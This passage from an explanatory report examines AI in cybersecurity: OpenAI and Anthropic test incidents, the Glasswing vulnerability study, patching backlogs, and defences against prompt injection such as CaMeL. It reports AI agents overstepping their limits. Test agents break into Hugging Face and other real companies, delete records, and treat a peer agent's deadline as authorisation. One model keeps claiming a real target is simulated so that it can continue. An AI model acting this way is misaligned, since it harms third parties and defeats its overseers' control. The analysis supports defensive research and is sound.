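The agents also influenced one another in a way that resembles prompt injection, though no outsider was involved. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents saw what was happening on the board and declined to take part.

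OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw that agents were messaging each other and had forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and they decided to let it continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had administrator-level control of the service and took it offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

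METR's findings are independent but not exhaustive. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the three had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Their investigation's scope did not include the earlier incidents or the attack on OpenAI's own cluster, so OpenAI's account of those is the only one.

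### The four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August and disclosed it on 9 September. In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. They said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

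| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and user data at a company that shared the fictional target's name; it also deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and through one of them a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated |
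| Internal research model | One unrelated company's online application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and the package stayed there for about an hour. None of the models had to break out of anything. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

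In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that nothing around them was real, but by September it had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same outputs without the preceding context. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task.

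Opus 4.7 responded better to information, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised it. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they look like a weak safeguard for Mythos 5. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

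Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. Isolation would not prevent every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

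### Would a ban on staff use have helped?

Some employers respond to these risks by forbidding staff to use AI. The table shows where such a ban would have made a difference.

| Route or case | Needs an attacker? | Permission that made the harm possible | Would a ban on staff use prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff disclosure | No | Staff can send confidential text to an outside service | Mostly, if staff obey |
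| Prompt injection | Yes | An agent that reads outsiders' text can also send data or change records | Only for agents that staff use |
| Data poisoning | Yes | Outsiders can add to the data a model learns from | No |
| Binance | Yes | An AI tool offered a way into engineers' computers, and one engineer could deploy software near the wallets | It would have removed one step |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | The agents' shared package service could reach the internet | No |
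| Anthropic's four incidents | No | The test machines had an open internet connection | No |

Banning staff from using chatbots works best against the disclosure of confidential information, but some employees will ignore the ban and use AI tools without approval, which is known as shadow AI. A ban does less to prevent prompt injection, because the company may still run an agent that answers customers' emails, and the agent will read whatever customers send, including any malicious instructions.

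A ban would have been useless to the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered, because the agents belonged to someone else. It might even have done harm, since Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

At Binance, a ban that covered internal tools would have blocked the attackers' route from one engineer's computer to the other two. It would not have stopped the fake recruiter or the infected assignment, and anyone who reached that computer another way could still have used the engineer's permission to deploy software.

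## How much do defenders gain from frontier AI?

Software makers with early access to Claude Mythos Preview have disclosed far more flaws in their products, including serious ones. So far there is no sign that attackers are exploiting fewer flaws in those products as a result. Open-source projects have fixed only a small share of the flaws AI has found in their code. The evidence on using AI to detect and stop attacks comes mostly from surveys and pilots.

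### The Project Glasswing study

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the AI model Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the launch to estimate how much defenders gained from access to the model.

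Disclosures might have risen after the launch anyway as other AI tools improved. To account for this, Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose firms with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while firms without it go from 10 to 15. Disclosures triple with access and grow by half without it, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). This estimate is valid only if disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

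Mosk compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join the programme later. Firms elsewhere are a less clean comparison group because Anthropic gave about 150 further organisations access in June without naming them. The data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them CVEs. The main estimates use the six months on either side of the launch.

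### What the firms found

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 more a month per firm from a starting average of 29. This estimate treats a doubling at a firm that discloses few flaws the same as a doubling at Microsoft. Mosk finds that disclosures roughly triple when he uses the number of flaws instead, which gives Microsoft and Google more weight.

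Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, or 23 more a month per firm. A flaw counts as high-impact if its potential damage scores above the median for all CVEs. That is a low bar, but a cut-off at the top quarter gives similar results. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled.

Disclosures also rose about as much for flaws that a machine cannot confirm as for flaws that it can, which are the kind AI finds most easily. For example, a program that mishandles its memory often crashes, so a model can test its guess with little effort. A missing permission check causes no crash because the program is running as written, so the model has to work out what the programmers intended.

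Mosk's analysis suggests that the firms were publishing newly discovered flaws rather than old ones they had held back. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change.

Some of the 120% rise came from people using tools other than Mythos Preview. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that it credited to its own staff before it had access to the model, and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders tripled from about 18 to 54 a month, although independent researchers could not use the model. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff make up only about a third of the total rise, though their true share is probably higher because many flaws have no named finder.

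### Outside researchers

Large software makers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and they were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

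If this is right, firms without Mythos Preview also gained something from it, because skilled people had more time for those firms' products. But the effect per person is small. The 981 researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years. Their reports on that code had also been falling slowly during 2025, so the model may not explain the whole decline.

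### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Attackers learn about flaws from disclosures, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk uses two catalogues of exploited flaws to date attacks, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and a larger one by the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

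A two-thirds drop in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit does not mean two thirds fewer attacks, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then find and disclose another 1,200 with AI, and attackers exploit none of those, the share drops to about 0.6%, though attackers still exploit 14 flaws. The extra disclosures alone would lower the share by nearly 0.8 points, and the difference between that and the measured drop of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error.

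The counts of exploited flaws fit this explanation. Attackers exploited too few Chinese flaws within three months of publication for a reliable comparison (eight, against 59 at the Glasswing firms), so Mosk compares the Glasswing firms' count with that of 26 large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With numbers this small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

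The number of zero-days did not change either, although their share of the firms' flaws fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms elsewhere. A drop in the number would be the most valuable gain. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas a model that searches code finds flaws whether or not anyone is exploiting them. A large batch of such finds lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same.

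The zero-day result does show that attackers were not yet using most of the added flaws. Defenders can pre-empt attackers only if that is true, but Mosk cautions that this alone isn't pre-emption. Any real decline in zero-days would probably come later, since attackers had prepared most of the April to September zero-days before the launch. With only about four zero-days a month, even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year.

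Fixing a hidden flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found it. There is some evidence that attackers might. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which one researcher found a flaw with AI and another then found it independently. Attackers with similar tools could presumably do the same. Mosk also finds that the added flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score that predicts exploitation, and that people published working exploit code for them about as often. Attackers may have had more flaws to choose from than they could use.

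Data from VulnCheck suggest the same for the first half of 2026. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing year on year, although the number of CVEs had risen sharply. Google's count of zero-days rose most sharply in August, after that period ended, so the flat trend may not have lasted.

### How far to trust the comparison

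The size of the estimated gain depends a good deal on the comparison. The table converts Mosk's estimates to percentages.

| Comparison | Rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | About 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | About 90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing separately for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | About 40% |
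| All Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | None |

The last row is reassuring because the method found no effect where no launch had happened. The third row allows for Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February and that Chinese firms could not use either. Part of the 120% may therefore reflect access to Anthropic's public models rather than to Mythos Preview. But some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so the allowance for Opus 4.6 may also remove some of Mythos Preview's effect.

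The 40% estimate is the closest measure of what Mythos Preview adds for a firm that can already buy the best public models, but it is also the least certain estimate and probably too low. It covers only the first two months, before the largest rise in disclosures. Anthropic also gave more than 40 unnamed organisations access at launch, and some of the 26 firms may have been among them.

These comparisons all measure the advantage of a better model over a worse one, because the Chinese firms also had access to AI. They could use domestic models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which were weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview but still quite capable.

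Anthropic chose large US firms whose software much of the world depends on as participants, and these firms might have been about to search their code harder anyway. Chinese firms also disclose under different rules. They must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and they may not share details with most foreign organisations. These rules wouldn't bias the result if they stayed constant, but a tightening after April would have reduced Chinese disclosures for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk finds no sign of a tightening. After the launch, Chinese vendors published about 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46. Public data can't show whether the authorities held back others.

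The study also follows makers only until they release a fix. Mosk did not observe whether users installed it, so the results do not show how secure the makers' customers became.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI systems seemed almost as good at fixing flaws as at finding them in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems had to find flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and write patches for them without human help. Together they found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, about four in five of those they found. But the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could test each patch automatically. Outside a contest, someone has to decide whether a reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it and whether the patch breaks something else.

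This work has not visibly slowed at the Glasswing firms. Mosk found that they fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, as quickly as before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Companies that distribute the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as fast as they used to, typically within a day.

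These figures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed yet, and there may be many. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Anthropic's figure covers about 50 partners, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many flaws are waiting to be fixed or disclosed.

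The queue is easier to see in open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, here as of 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

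Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the stages are not a strict sequence. Outside firms had checked only about one candidate in six, and maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The backlog is also growing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates on 8 October and had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

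Finding flaws faster brings limited gains because people still have to fix them. Suppose a skilled person takes 20 hours to find a flaw and another 10 to confirm, patch and test it. If AI did all the finding, each flaw would still take 10 hours of staff time, so the same staff could fix three times as many. To fix more than that, they would need AI to take over some of the checking and patching too.

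Critics think the gain has been smaller than Anthropic suggests. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and finds that attackers have exploited two of them. He counts 217 fixes in the public ledger of individual findings, whereas Anthropic's headline total of 629 includes fixes released without an advisory. Both counts are small compared with the 5,087 reports, though many reports are recent and maintainers may still act on them.

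Garrity also asks how Anthropic can claim that 94% of the reviewed findings are genuine when its ledger marks 1,654 as duplicates. Anthropic counts a finding as genuine if the flaw exists, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. The 94% therefore shows that the models rarely report flaws that don't exist, but not how many reports were worth a maintainer's time.

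It is a weaker criticism that few of the flaws Anthropic found have been exploited, because the aim is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. More seriously, Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic releases too little detail for others to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Mosk's results weaken his denial somewhat, but they can't refute it because they don't compare models on the same code.

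The small team that maintains curl, a data-transfer program, signed up for Anthropic's scanning service in late October. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one automated email, as lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The scanner rated 44 of them low in severity. Of the first 34 claims it analysed, the team found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones.

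Stenberg wants to keep getting such reports. Two weeks earlier, replying to people who told him to disregard anything made with AI, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". He says they point to actual problems, though only sometimes to vulnerabilities. A maintainer still has to read each one to find out whether it describes a vulnerability.

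Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to write patches. Companies with paid staff cope better. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a product that searches customers' own code. Anthropic says this is because these companies can change their code themselves, while open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. Money would help maintainers deal with the reports, and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants for this purpose from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others.

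Once a patch comes out, administrators still have to install it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Installing patches without testing them is risky. After Microsoft's April update, some servers that manage company logins could get stuck restarting, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Administrators also use severity scores and other details from NIST to decide what to install first, but NIST has stopped trying to add these to every new CVE. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers have exploited and flaws in software that is critical or that the US government uses.

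Few of these flaws are urgent. Of roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so Hackaday advises administrators to start with those. This makes the workload manageable, but it means waiting until attackers have exploited a flaw before fixing it. An organisation that follows the advice therefore gains little when flaws are discovered before attackers exploit them, though Mosk finds that most of the benefit comes from such discoveries.

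Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, is trying to shorten the wait for patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Customers who choose this have to do the testing themselves, which may be a reasonable choice when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

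### Detection and response

Defenders also use AI to detect and respond to intrusions. There is less evidence of how well this works, because companies rarely publish which attacks they missed. There are individual successes besides Hugging Face's in July. For example, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy report from another US think tank, argues strongly for AI-enabled monitoring and repair but acknowledges that the strongest results still come from controlled or pilot settings.

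Security teams report mixed results from AI. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* describes a survey of 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The share of practitioners actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year. Nearly half of respondents said AI had saved time and money by reducing manual work. But 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response, up from 45%, and two thirds said AI had misled them at least once in the past year.

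The rise in reported failures from 45% to 63% doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse. If both percentages are shares of all practitioners, reported failures grew more slowly than use, and the failure rate among users may have fallen. If they are shares of only those who use AI, failures became more common. Newer users may also be trying AI on harder tasks. Only 27% described their use of AI as mature.

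According to SANS, security teams see the hours that AI saves, but fewer of them track the share of real threats it catches. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 20 are real attacks. An AI tool closes 9,000 of them before anyone sees them, and two of those are real. The staff have 90% fewer alerts to read, and the tool was right about 99.98% of the alerts it closed, but it missed one in ten of the real attacks. To notice this, someone has to keep checking a sample of the closed alerts, which takes up some of the time saved.

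AI may also add to defenders' work by writing flawed code. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10% of cases. A company that uses AI both to write more of its software and to search it for flaws may end up with more flaws than before or fewer, depending on whether AI introduces them faster than it helps remove them.

### How much defenders let agents do

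AI agents would save defenders the most time if they could act without waiting for a person, but most companies do not want that yet. In PwC's survey, 22% of respondents would authorise agents to take defensive actions without any human approval, 38% would allow partial autonomy, and 36% preferred that people lead every action with AI in support. Besides doubts about reliability, 46% named accountability and the difficulty of explaining an AI's decisions among their top barriers, and 44% of CISOs named a lack of staff skilled in overseeing AI.

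This caution can delay a response, and how much the delay matters depends on how fast the attack is. In the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic described, a company with someone on duty around the clock could have approved a response in time. At a company whose security staff have gone home, the agent's request for approval may wait until morning. Smaller firms are the least likely to have night staff and would gain the most from an agent that acts alone, but they may also be the least able to check what it did.

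The damage from a wrong decision varies too. Respondents were most willing to let agents add background information to threat reports (49%), quarantine or delete phishing emails (47%), and remove malware and repair systems (46%). A wrongly quarantined email is easy to restore, but a mistaken repair on a payment server could shut down the business. It's surprising that nearly as many respondents would let agents make repairs.

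PwC recommends deciding how much autonomy to give an agent based on the checks between its actions and their consequences. If an outcome has to be right every time, the agent's action should first pass a check that the agent cannot influence, though a person need not perform it. For example, a company could let an agent disconnect an infected laptop at any hour, while a separate program blocks any command that would disconnect more than five machines or affect the payment system until an engineer approves it.

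## Should organisations restrict AI use or control its data and access?

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023, after employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, *Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). A company in that position could instead let staff use AI but limit what the AI can read, which systems it can change and where it can send information.

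The argument for controls over bans has four premises:

1. A ban gives up useful work.
2. Staff evade the ban by using unapproved tools (shadow AI).
3. Evasion removes the oversight the company would have had over an approved tool.
4. The harm an AI system can do depends mostly on what it can reach, so a company can prevent most of the harm without a ban.

Kiteworks' *The AI Security Paradox* argues that blocking AI pushes its use into "shadow channels", and that whether AI helps or harms a company's security depends entirely on whether the company governs the AI's access to data. Kiteworks sells software that governs this access. OpenAI, which sells agents, gives similar advice in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). Both companies may be right, but neither tests whether blocking AI leads to evasion.

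### What a ban gives up

A ban on AI would reduce productivity much more for some teams than for others. Canale and Soulis cite one experiment in which programmers finished a well-defined task 55.8% faster with AI, and a randomised trial in which experienced developers working on mature code took 19% longer with it. Both studies used much older models than today's, so the gains from AI are probably larger now.

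Kiteworks also cites a World Economic Forum finding that organisations using AI extensively in security had breach costs up to $1.9 million lower and resolved breaches about 80 days sooner. Those organisations may also have had bigger security budgets and more staff, so AI may not explain the whole difference. The flaws that software makers have found by using AI are better evidence that defenders would lose something if organisations restricted it.

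A ban can also burden some employees more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes people who felt they had to choose between using AI in secret and working more slowly than their colleagues.

### Do bans drive AI use underground?

In a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. These figures don't separate people under an AI ban from everyone else, so the 44% could include someone who pasted a client's details into an approved chatbot.

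Some of this use may come from not knowing the AI policy rather than evading it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 41 of the 65 people asked knew of no AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only six said they knew the policy and followed it. People also hide AI use that nobody has banned. In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), one worker kept quiet because the employer's AI policies were still in draft, and another because older colleagues looked down on the technology.

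The interviews with blind and low-vision professionals offer more direct evidence. Eight participants worked for companies that disallowed generative AI, and some admitted using it anyway. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop to keep it off company devices. This shows that some employees use AI despite bans, but not that bans increase unapproved use. Researchers would have to measure AI use before and after a ban, or compare similar companies with and without one, to show an increase.

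The answer also depends on what organisations count. Suppose 600 employees use a chatbot that their company allows. The company then bans chatbots, and 200 of them continue in secret. The number of unapproved users has risen from zero to 200, but the total number of users has fallen by two thirds. If the people who stopped were as likely as the others to paste in confidential text, disclosures have also fallen by two thirds. The ban could still make things worse if the remaining 200 were the heaviest users, or if they moved from a business account with a proper contract to free accounts whose provider trains on their text.

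Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which banning AI leaves about as much risk as baseline measures do. That result depends on the parameters the model's builders chose, so it can't replace observing what staff do. On present evidence, a company should expect some staff to ignore a ban, but it has no good reason to assume that the ban will increase how much data they disclose.

Controls can also lead staff to work around them. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users towards "less governed alternatives". If the approved assistant can't open the files staff need, they have much the same reason to use their own tools as they would under a ban.

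### What the company can still see

When employees evade restrictions on AI, the company has less oversight of how they use it. It has no record of what an employee types into a chatbot on a personal laptop, and it has trouble detecting agents on its own computers. Using a chatbot in a browser leaves traces in the company's web traffic. But an agent may reach its model through a network shared with unrelated services, and a model running on the computer may not need an outside connection.

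The company also can't identify an agent by its behaviour alone, because a program that installs software packages also contacts a remote service and runs commands. The detector that Canale and Soulis built therefore also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, which AI tools are on the machine and how the user has configured them. In a test on one workstation, it found all 12 simulated agents in most runs and never mistook an ordinary program with the same behaviour for an agent. But when an agent connected only from time to time, only about one scan in three caught it. If scans were independent, the chance of six in a row missing such an agent would be about 9% ((2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09). The detector shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything.

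Allowing AI doesn't guarantee oversight either. In the 2025 survey, 70% of employees who regularly used AI for work used free public tools, and only 42% used tools from their employer. The company has to offer tools good enough that staff prefer them.

Canale and Soulis also cite IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a breach. Shadow AI contributed to a breach at one in five of them, and 37% had a policy for governing AI or finding unapproved tools. Breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average. The sample leaves out organisations without a breach, so the one-in-five figure doesn't measure a typical company's risk. The extra cost may partly reflect weak security overall, since a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also keep poor track of its other software.

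### How far harm depends on reach

In the breaches at Binance and Hugging Face, the damage depended heavily on what an engineer's computer or a test agent could reach. ITPro's *IT teams are bullish on AI tools* gives another example. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens (digital keys) that connected Drift, an AI chatbot, to its users' Salesforce customer databases, and copied data from several hundred of these databases. According to the security company Heimdal, most of the affected teams had not set up Drift themselves. A rule against staff using chatbots would have helped them only if it had also covered this connection. Narrower permissions would have reduced what the attackers could copy.

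The harm an AI system can do therefore seems to depend largely on what it can reach, but Kiteworks overstates this by saying that harm depends entirely on access to data. An employee who types a confidential figure into a chatbot on their own phone bypasses every limit on the company's AI systems. An AI system with no sensitive access can still give bad advice or write flawed code.

### How each control works

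Most of the controls are older than AI agents. Consider an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

Data classification means labelling information by its sensitivity, so that software can enforce a rule such as "this agent may not open anything marked confidential". Copies of the data need the same label. If an agent copies a supplier's bank details into an unlabelled summary, the rule won't protect the details in the summary.

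Under least privilege, an invoice agent can read purchase orders but not personnel files. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task, as well as limiting which systems it can use. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, so the company needs a separate rule requiring approval for new commitments.

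Short-lived credentials expire within perhaps minutes or hours, so a thief who finds one after that can't use it. They don't stop an attacker who acts at once. Switching off an agent may leave its credentials working, and cancelling the credentials may not stop a job already under way. OpenAI therefore advises companies to prepare both to switch off agents and to cancel their credentials.

Isolation means running the agent in an environment where it can't reach other systems. Any shared service can undermine this. For example, OpenAI's test agents got online through the service that installed their software packages.

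A company can limit outgoing data by letting the agent contact only approved addresses and by scanning what it sends for sensitive data such as account numbers. Opening a web page can also send data, because the web address can contain it. If an injected instruction makes the agent open a page on the attacker's site with a customer's account number in the address, the attacker receives the number.

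Human approval is most useful for actions where a mistake would be damaging or hard to undo, such as payments and messages to customers. The approver needs to see what will change and who will receive it, not just the name of the tool. Approval works less well when requests are frequent. If an agent sends an employee 200 requests a day and each takes a minute to check carefully, checking them all takes more than three hours, and the employee will probably start approving them without checking. Even if a person approves every outgoing message, the agent could still use another channel to disclose sensitive data it has already read.

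Logs record who requested a task, which agent did it and what changed. They don't prevent a leak, but without them the company may not learn that one happened or which credentials to cancel. Logs can also become a store of sensitive data, so OpenAI advises keeping the details of decisions and as little of the content as possible.

### An email agent with three powers

Suppose an agent handles a sales manager's email. It can read the company's contracts, read messages from strangers, and send email. A stranger sends a request for a quote that contains a hidden instruction to attach the company's contract with its largest customer to the reply. This attack needs all three abilities, so removing any one of them stops it.

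| Power removed | Leak that becomes impossible | Task lost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' messages | A stranger's email can't make the agent send the contract | Answering enquiries from new customers | Instructions could arrive from a colleague's hijacked account or in a saved document |
| Reading private files | The agent can't disclose a contract it has never seen | Preparing quotes based on earlier contracts | The agent could offer a stranger an absurd discount |
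| Sending data out | The agent can't deliver the contract to the stranger | Replying without the manager | The agent could write a misleading draft that the manager then sends |

The company has to remove each power completely, by blocking every route to it. An agent that can't open the contracts folder may still find a contract attached to an old email, and one that can't send email may still be able to send data out by opening web addresses.

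The best choice depends on the work. The sales manager loses little by reading drafts before they go out. A support desk with thousands of messages a day can't check every draft, so it might do better to let the agent answer without review, using only public product information.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

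The rule is easy to apply, but Meta gives no figures for how many tasks agents can no longer complete under it. The rule also covers only the most serious effects of prompt injection, and Meta cautions that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning. An agent that writes code on a company's live systems and reads only trusted text satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake.

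### Separating plans from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three powers but prevents strangers' text from adding to its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the emails, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The reading model processes the emails but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

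Suppose the sales manager asks the agent to summarise today's enquiries and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. The planning model writes a three-step program: fetch the enquiries, have the reading model summarise them, and send the summary to Priya. If one enquiry contains an instruction to send a contract to a stranger, that instruction may distort the reading model's summary. But the program has no step that opens the contract or writes to the stranger, and the reading model can't add one.

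Some attacks work without adding a step to the agent's task. If the manager asks the agent to send a contract to the address given in an email, an attacker might supply that address. To guard against this, a company can give the interpreter rules about data, such as allowing contracts to go only to approved recipients.

The main drawback is that the agent has to plan before it has seen the data. If an email shows that another document is needed, an ordinary agent can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model had included that step in the plan.

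*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with task performance comparable to that of undefended agents. Later tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance. They used five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to cooperate. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

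The loss was greater for weaker models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware, on AgentDojo. The table gives averages for four of the set-ups. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permissions for each request, and ordinary software enforces the list. CapLite is Xu and colleagues' own design.

| Defence | Normal tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tokens per task |
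|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 16.7 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8 | 4.9 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9 | 0.14 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1 | 0 | 17,100 |

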